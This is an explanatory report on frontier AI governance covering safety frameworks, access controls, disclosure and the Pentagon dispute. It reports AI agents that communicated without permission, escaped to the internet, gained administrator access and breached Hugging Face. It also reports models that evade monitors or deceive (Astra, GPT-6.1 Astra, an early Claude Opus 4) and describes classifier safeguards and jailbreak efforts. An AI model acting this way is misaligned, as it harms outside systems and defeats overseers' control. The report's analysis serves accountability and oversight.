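Anthropic also revises its rules often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 20 months to May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. Some changes were small. Version 3.1, for example, mainly clarified two passages that readers had found unclear. Still, an assessor has to check which version applied on the day of a decision.

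OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the company had not updated it for 17 months. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides on them, so he can rewrite the rules meant to restrain him. Anthropic's earlier rules were better on this point because changes needed board approval after consultation with the trust.

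### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The two documents differ in scope and in what they require OpenAI to do.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | OpenAI's own rules for the most serious risks | Compliance with the law |
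| Harm it covers | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Internal use | Covers significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
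| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them when it judges deeper testing necessary and they are available | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Who hears of changes | The Safety Advisory Group reviews them | The Safety and Security Committee sees material changes "for oversight" |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. This criticism is fair about halting development and internal use, but the newer framework covers much smaller disasters and adds a category for harmful manipulation. OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law (announcement of 28 May, OpenAI, 2026).

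OpenAI designated the newer document as its official framework under SB 53 and faces penalties for violating it. The rule that would stop OpenAI from developing a Critical model appears only in the older document, which OpenAI can abandon with fewer consequences.

### The committee's two formal delays

The Safety and Security Committee has delayed models at least twice. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that the committee's requests for information before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted.

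Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that a mission guardian at a frontier developer has used its stop authority. It shows that the committee does more than receive reports. But he described requests that OpenAI accepted, so nobody has seen what would happen if the chief executive refused one. OpenAI also has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. These details matter because a three-month delay that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power than a two-day delay to finish a test.

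Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer making this kind of claim should name the person who is responsible for the decision, give a date and a measurable number, and show that somebody has used or tested the stop under independent observation. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, because a company that listens early seldom needs a formal stop. By that measure, the informal delays Kolter mentioned may matter more than the two formal ones. The committee could publish a count of both without revealing anything about the models.

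### Who knew what in the July 2026 incident

The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the attack never involved a release decision. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Nobody recognised the wider significance |
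| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents in an evaluation | They let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | Agents caused an outage. The leaders handling it did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May | They repaired the system and restarted cyber evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents |
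| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | It introduced stricter controls |

The most important decision came on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff made it. They lacked the information from May, and public accounts do not show that they consulted the Safety Advisory Group or anyone senior.

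The Preparedness Framework may have covered the prototype, since it applies to significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI's published accounts do not mention any such decision. Even if the group did consider the prototype, the procedure has a weakness, because the group judges a model from the results of its capability tests, and here running the tests was itself dangerous. OpenAI had also reduced the model's safeguards to measure what it could do.

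Anthropic and Meta later said that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during testing. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to some large internal deployments, but a review before wide internal use can still come after the first risky test.

OpenAI had told the Safety and Security Committee about the incident by the time it made the incident public. On 21 July it said that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls (OpenAI, 2026). Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune that the committee was overseeing the company's review. The public record does not show whether the committee knew about the warnings in May and June or the decision to restart evaluations in July. If it did not know about them, it had no chance to use its powers before the attack.

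OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and admitted that some early signs should have triggered a faster response. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The 30-minute rule may be the most useful change because it makes stopping the default after a severe alert, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it improved the monitors using knowledge of that incident, so they may do less well in an unfamiliar one.

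Outsiders still depend heavily on OpenAI's account. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that the company had not released the relevant logs and that significant questions remained. The committee's minutes would be more useful for judging governance, because they would show when its members first heard of the problem, what they asked and whether they considered stopping the evaluations.

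### Astra and the rule about halting development

Soon after the incident, OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time, to Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring.

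The incident and the finding about Astra also led to other delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time, as were many other workloads. The new monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

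OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the preliminary finding.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also said it expected to write that standard before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when Astra reached it. Some work on Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that the preliminary finding did not trigger the rule, and that it specified the necessary safeguards in its August announcements. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising the safeguards "at the moment of need".

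The objection is strong. OpenAI made real sacrifices and appears to have improved Astra's safety, but it set the standard in the same weeks that it was trying to meet it. If OpenAI had written the standard in advance, the Safety and Security Committee, or anyone else, could have checked whether the company had weakened it to release the model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor, and could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. Under the framework, the chief executive or his designee decides whether to accept such remaining risks. None of OpenAI's four announcements between 7 August and 3 September names the person who decided or mentions the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI did add a requirement that new models of this kind pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them.

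Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did badly on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. CBS News quoted the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling Astra 6.1 but argues that no private company should be making that decision. OpenAI cancelled it just before its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which is a reason to doubt that the cancellation was a publicity stunt. The case shows that OpenAI can give up a commercially valuable launch without a law forcing it to. It is weaker evidence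 about the company's governance, because OpenAI has not said whether the chief executive accepted a recommendation, the committee insisted, or everyone agreed.

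## How access to models is sold and restricted

A developer can release a dangerous model and still hold back its most dangerous abilities. In the earlier virus example, the developer could start selling the model at once but send every question about viruses to a weaker model. It would keep most of the $200 million a month while its staff built better safeguards. This works only if customers never get their own copy of the model.

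### How an API works

Suppose an insurer wants to use Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API to summarise a long claim file:

1. The insurer's software sends the file over the internet with a secret key that identifies its account.
2. Anthropic's servers check the key and the account's rate limit, which caps how much it can use the model in a given period.
3. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, check the text. If they flag it, the insurer gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.
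4. Otherwise Fable writes the summary on chips in a data centre, and the servers send it back.
5. Anthropic bills by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. It charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a 10,000-token file and a 1,000-token summary cost 12 cents.

The insurer never receives the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anthropic can therefore keep records of the insurer's requests, lower its rate limit, tighten the classifiers or close its account. It can also update the model or stop offering it.

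A developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of these powers. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without an account, train away its safeguards and pass it on. If the developer discovers a danger the next day, it can take down the file but can't recall the copies. A board's decision to publish weights is therefore irreversible, unlike an API launch, which it can reverse within hours.

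### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation, so it first published a version less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave OpenAI time to watch for misuse, but it could not have recalled any version once people had downloaded it.

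In June 2020, OpenAI let approved applicants use GPT-3 through an API but kept the weights, partly for commercial reasons. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this as an early example of a broader method, in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy. The method needs use controls, which determine who can use the model and for what, and other controls that stop users from modifying or copying the model, because otherwise they could remove the use controls.

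Shevlane argues that developers cannot get the same result by publishing some parts of a model and withholding others. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to generate its replies. Users either could not make it work or found substitute code online and had the whole thing, so the partial release did not allow good uses while preventing bad ones.

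### The main routes to a model

| Route | Example | Who can use it | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | ChatGPT, Claude.ai | Anyone with an account | The developer |
| Direct API | Claude Platform | Programmers and businesses | Usually the developer |
| Cloud resale | Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company's customers | Depends on the cloud service |
| Vetted access | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations | The developer or the customer |
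| Internal use only | The prototype in the Hugging Face attack | The developer's staff and AI agents | The developer |
| Open weights | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Anyone who downloads it | Whoever runs the copy |

A developer often provides access to the same model in several ways. It has the most control over internal use, but outsiders are least likely to notice a problem there.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one model as two products. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. Both products cost the same.

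In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software, because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the new classifiers the company introduced that June to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

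The safeguards affect some customers much more than the average suggests. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, so a biologist lost much of what they were paying for, while an ordinary programmer lost almost nothing. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a third version, with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber ones left in place. Because safeguards can vary by customer, an assessor should ask for the full list of versions as well as the names on the price list.

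This arrangement depends on how well the classifiers work. When Fable 5 launched, outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic said that ruling them out was probably impossible. The company relies on making such techniques slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them first.

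OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and gives verified security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. It admits individuals who prove their identity, as well as organisations. This is fairer to independent researchers, but an identity check reveals less about someone's intentions than their employer's reputation does.

### Open weights at Meta and in China

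Meta's experience shows how hard it is to share weights with only a few people. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and they leaked within about a week. Meta then let almost anyone download Llama 2 and its successors, though the largest companies needed permission. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not release its weights.

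DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their leading models, often under licences that allow commercial use and modification. Alibaba has done the same with many of its Qwen models but has sold some of the largest only through an API. Open weights help Chinese developers reach foreign companies that would not send data to a server in China. They also let any cloud company host the model and undercut the developer's price, which makes it harder for the developer to earn money from the model.

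OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, both less capable than its best models. Releasing a model well behind the frontier gives researchers something to study, and it adds little danger if others have already released equally capable models.

### Who can see misuse

Some misuse can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a question, hoping that one gets past the safeguards, or split a cyberattack into many innocent-looking tasks. For this reason, Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all prompts sent to Fable and Mythos, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Many businesses previously had contracts for "zero data retention", under which Anthropic stored nothing.

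The rule also covered sales through cloud companies. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic handles the records for customers who buy from it directly or use its own platform on Amazon's cloud, but records from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's agent platform stay in the customer's cloud environment. An assessor should ask who receives a warning about a cloud company's customer, and whether the developer can suspend that customer itself. Someone also has to be able to compare records from both clouds if an attacker uses two at once.

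Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses found the 30-day rule hard to accept. Anthropic discussed the problem in its October filing, and Mowshowitz listed it among the reasons the company had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. Many of Anthropic's business customers can leave at short notice, so the company has reason to take their objections seriously.

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise on data retention, which it designed with more than 100 customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). A customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse and send any warning to the customer's staff, without requiring an Anthropic employee to look at them. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic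 softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers could now keep the data themselves. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

The compromise should work well against stolen passwords and rogue employees, because a bank's security team can investigate both faster than Anthropic can. It works less well if the customer's management is behind the misuse, because the warning then goes to the people responsible.

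The transition was harder to defend because Anthropic, after customers complained, gave up for several months a safeguard it had called necessary. In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that checking each request separately and then discarding the data was "not sufficient", but it also let eligible customers go back to zero retention until the new system was ready. These customers are probably among the least likely to attack anyone. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the classifiers still check their requests in real time, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption.

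### Power over dependent customers

A business that builds a product on another company's model can lose access to it with little warning. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic did not want to supply a competitor. A supplier is entitled to make that choice, but it also affected Windsurf's customers, who had done nothing to provoke it.

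A government can also force a developer to cut off access. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June.

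The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and sells Claude alongside its own models. The researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The government has not published its own case, so only Anthropic's side of the technical argument is available.

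Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The episode was encouraging for safety in one respect, because a developer withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, which nobody could do with open weights. But customers in every country learned that their access depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

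### The Pentagon's objection to usage conditions

Developers also restrict models through contracts that forbid certain uses. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test of these restrictions, because the Pentagon was powerful enough to contest them.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through Palantir, a software company, since November 2024. According to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a March 2026 court decision, the Pentagon began using a version called Claude Gov in March 2025. It had different safeguards from the civilian models, and Anthropic had dropped some of its usual usage restrictions. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about the restrictions that remained. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance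 of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The government argued that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that might "pull the plug" because of its views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). It said elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should decide how the military fights. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions and had no legal authority to do so. An Anthropic executive said in a March court filing that the company could not switch off or alter a model already running in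 the military's systems.

The California court ruled for Anthropic in August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called the government's record of its reasons "slim". SiliconANGLE quotes Judge Rita Lin's finding that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of its views. She also noted that officials had indicated shortly before the ban that Anthropic might be essential to national security.

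On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude's built-in safeguards had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would change Claude's design to block work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

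That reasoning applies well beyond this contract. The majority treated a developer's power to change its model as a security risk to the customer, and Shevlane's method depends on that power. The executive's assurance addresses a sudden cut-off, but Anthropic could still build whatever restrictions it chose into the next version of Claude.

While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it has lost its case for the wider penalties. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists it as still open in November.

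Anthropic kept its two conditions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The conditions prevented the Pentagon from using Claude for the excluded purposes, but it could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, and said that running its model from the cloud would let it keep its safeguards in place. Usage conditions can keep a developer from taking part in a use it objects to, but they prevent that use only if every capable supplier insists on them.

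Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study company law, think corporate structure helps explain the two companies' behaviour. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that OpenAI can present a defence contract as income for its Foundation's charitable work, while Anthropic has no charitable owner whose work would justify the income. Goldblatt attributed the same difference to the leaders' convictions. The Foundation's stake makes a defence contract easier to justify, but nothing public suggests that Anthropic's trust took part in the decision to refuse, so the leaders' convictions seem the simpler explanation.

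### Safety, concentrated power and outside researchers

Closed access has the better safety record for the most dangerous abilities, because a developer can correct its mistakes. But it also lets a few companies decide who gets the best tools. If Anthropic does not approve a hospital group or a small country's cyber defence agency for Mythos, that organisation has to defend itself with weaker tools, perhaps against an attacker who has found a way around the safeguards.

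Shevlane anticipated this objection and replied that the developer could hand these decisions to another body, or a government could regulate them. By 2026 this had partly happened. Anthropic said it was expanding access to Mythos "in consultation with the US government". But the June order shows that government involvement can concentrate power further, especially as it affects people in other countries. Published criteria, a deadline for answering applications and a right of appeal would help excluded defenders more than a second powerful gatekeeper would.

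Outside researchers using an API see only a model's answers, so they can't examine its internal workings. They may be unable to repeat an experiment after the developer updates the model, and the classifiers can block legitimate safety research. Shevlane suggests letting academics run tests on a model's internals without receiving the weights. Until developers offer this widely, independent researchers will do much of their research on internals with open-weight models and have to guess whether the results hold for stronger ones.

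Restricting access also helps only for a limited time. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, organisations with early access to a model like Mythos have about that long to use it to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similar model.

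## What developers publish and what they keep secret

A developer that keeps its model's weights private controls most of what outsiders can learn about the model. Frontier developers publish a lot about how well their models perform, less about what could go wrong, and very little about how they built them. They often give the same reasons for secrecy that protects the public as for secrecy that mainly protects the company.

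### Kinds of information and reasons for secrecy

| Information | What companies usually publish | What they usually withhold | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Safety research, scientific applications, older methods | Techniques behind their current models | Competition |
| Architecture and size | Both, for open-weight models | Nearly everything, for closed models | Competition, sometimes misuse |
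| Training data | Broad categories, such as web pages and licensed text | Most sources, amounts and filtering rules | Competition, legal exposure |
| Test results | Benchmark scores, summaries of danger tests | Test questions, full methods, many early results | Misuse |
| Incidents | Cases that affected outsiders | Near misses inside the company | Security, legal exposure |
| Safety methods | General descriptions | Exact filter rules, gaps in monitoring | Misuse, security |
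| Internal models | Little before release | Abilities, how staff use them | Competition, security |
| Governance documents | Charters, safety frameworks | Contracts, minutes, board resolutions | Confidentiality |

All of these reasons can be sound. The simplest check is to ask who could do harm with the information, and how. In the earlier virus example, the developer should not publish the model's advice, or test questions that describe steps towards growing the virus. But it could safely publish how many questions it asked, who wrote them and how the model's score compared with an expert's. The risk of misuse doesn't justify withholding those details.

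To judge whether secrecy is justified, an assessor can also check whether the company publishes the same kind of information when it is flattering. A developer that announces every benchmark record but withholds its deception test results as sensitive is not applying a consistent rule. Justified secrecy usually has an end date, such as the day a software flaw is fixed, and the company can normally show the information to a regulator or evaluator in confidence.

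Companies seldom mention legal risk, but it probably explains much of their silence about training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, and a developer that listed its sources would give future plaintiffs evidence against it. Companies therefore have a real reason to keep their sources secret, though this secrecy protects only them.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind became less open

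When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote privately to fellow co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, because the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued.

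In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was still publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It did not give competition as a reason. In 2020, OpenAI still reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and listed the main datasets used to train it.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge, a technology news site, that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. By that account, OpenAI was withholding information mainly because of competition, which the Charter had not given as a reason for doing so. This still matters because the 2025 agreement with California requires OpenAI to follow the Charter as its principles.

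In 2017, Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month wait and more layers of approval for "strategic" papers on generative AI. An employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. If that is true, the rules protected Google's reputation as well as its techniques. The same employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on flaws in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

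Withholding some research can be good for safety. A paper on how to train stronger models helps every competitor, including careless ones, so a developer worried about a race has a good reason not to publish it. This reason doesn't apply to evidence about a model's dangers, which outsiders need to judge the developer's decisions.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the most systematic measure of what AI companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item a company discloses adequately. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

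The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Compared with 2024, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked at the top in 2023 and at the bottom in 2025.

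Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was well above average.

Effort also affects the scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. Anthropic and xAI did not, so the researchers gathered public information about them. Anthropic still disclosed everything OpenAI did except a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws and a policy on retaining and deleting data, and it disclosed some things OpenAI did not.

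Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. Stanford HAI says xAI shared nothing about its data, its model's risks or the steps it took to reduce those risks.

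Releasing weights does not make a company open about other things. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the overall average, although anyone could download the models being scored. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better on the Stanford index, earning around five times as many points as the rest for openness about the inputs to their models. This may be because business customers are better placed to insist on answers.

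The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by describing bad practices in full. It also gives disclosing the water used in a training run the same weight as naming the outsiders who tested a model for danger. The 2025 scores cover models that developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and date from before California's disclosure law took effect. An assessor will learn more from a few individual indicators than from the total score, especially the indicators on the division of compute between teams, the organisation chart, the body that reviews releases and the whistleblower policy.

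### System cards and risk reports

Developers put most of what they disclose about danger in system cards, which some call model cards. A full card describes a model's training in general terms and reports tests for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception. It also describes the safeguards and usually states which level of the developer's safety framework the model has reached. Some cards are more than a hundred pages long.

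A system card can contain information the company would rather not publish. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before launch. Readers had to trust Anthropic about the fix, but they would not have known about the problem without the card.

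A risk report sets out a company's case that the danger from its models, including those only its own staff use, is acceptable at a given time. Anthropic made regular risk reports part of its safety policy in February 2026. These reports may be more useful than system cards, because an unreleased model may never have a card.

The developer writes both kinds of document, chooses most of the tests and decides what to leave out. Outside evaluators usually check only parts of the work, often in the last days before launch. Wan and colleagues found that companies seldom gave enough detail for others to repeat their tests, and that only some let outsiders test a model before release.

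Redactions make checking harder still. If a developer writes that its model scored [removed] on a test of virus knowledge, below the danger threshold of [removed], readers can't tell whether it scored a reassuring 5 against a threshold of 50 or came close to the threshold with a 49. After seeing examples missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer could reduce the problem by marking every cut and letting an independent reader state whether the missing material changes the conclusion.

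Developers sometimes publish a model card after customers have already built the model into their products. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August.

Companies have even more freedom to keep quiet about incidents that stay inside the company. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not attacked another company, OpenAI might have treated all this as an internal engineering problem. An OpenAI employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while". An assessor should therefore ask for a count of near misses.

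### Contracts that silenced former staff

Former employees are one of the few sources of information about a company that it does not control, and OpenAI used contracts to keep them quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars for long-serving employees.

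Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, expecting to lose equity that he put at about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and carried his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but the threat of losing equity could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Within days the company began releasing former staff from the agreement.

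Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, though it had never tied them to vested equity. It said it was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Because of these contracts, the silence of former OpenAI employees before 2024 is poor evidence that they had nothing to report. Today an assessor can ask for the standard exit agreement and check whether it restricts criticism, whether it is itself confidential, and what a person loses by refusing to sign.

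### What a stock market listing reveals

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had no duty to file anything, so while Anthropic kept the agreement behind the trust private, outsiders had to work from the company's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware makes available to the public. The certificate exempted the trust's entry into a "Voting Agreement" from a rule on share transfers and borrowed a definition from that agreement, which is how loops learned that a second private contract existed.

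Anthropic revealed the 85% majority needed to dissolve the trust only when it listed, three years after setting the trust up. It had offered no convincing safety reason for withholding the number. Publishing it earlier would have helped the public judge a structure that Anthropic presented as a protection for them, without helping anyone misuse a model.

The filing also disclosed Anthropic's revenue, its compute contracts, the terms on which customers can leave and the founders' special share. Such a document carries much more legal risk than a blog post about safety, so companies have good reason to be careful in it. Under US securities law, buyers can sue a company over a materially false or misleading registration statement even if the mistake was innocent. Directors can also be liable unless they took reasonable care.

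Regulators do not vouch for a prospectus's contents, however. On the cover of its November amendment, Anthropic had to state that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had not judged the prospectus's "accuracy or adequacy". The disclosure rules also serve investors rather than the public. They led Anthropic to disclose payments it owes as late as 2045, but they do not specifically require it to report how many people work on safety or how much compute they get.

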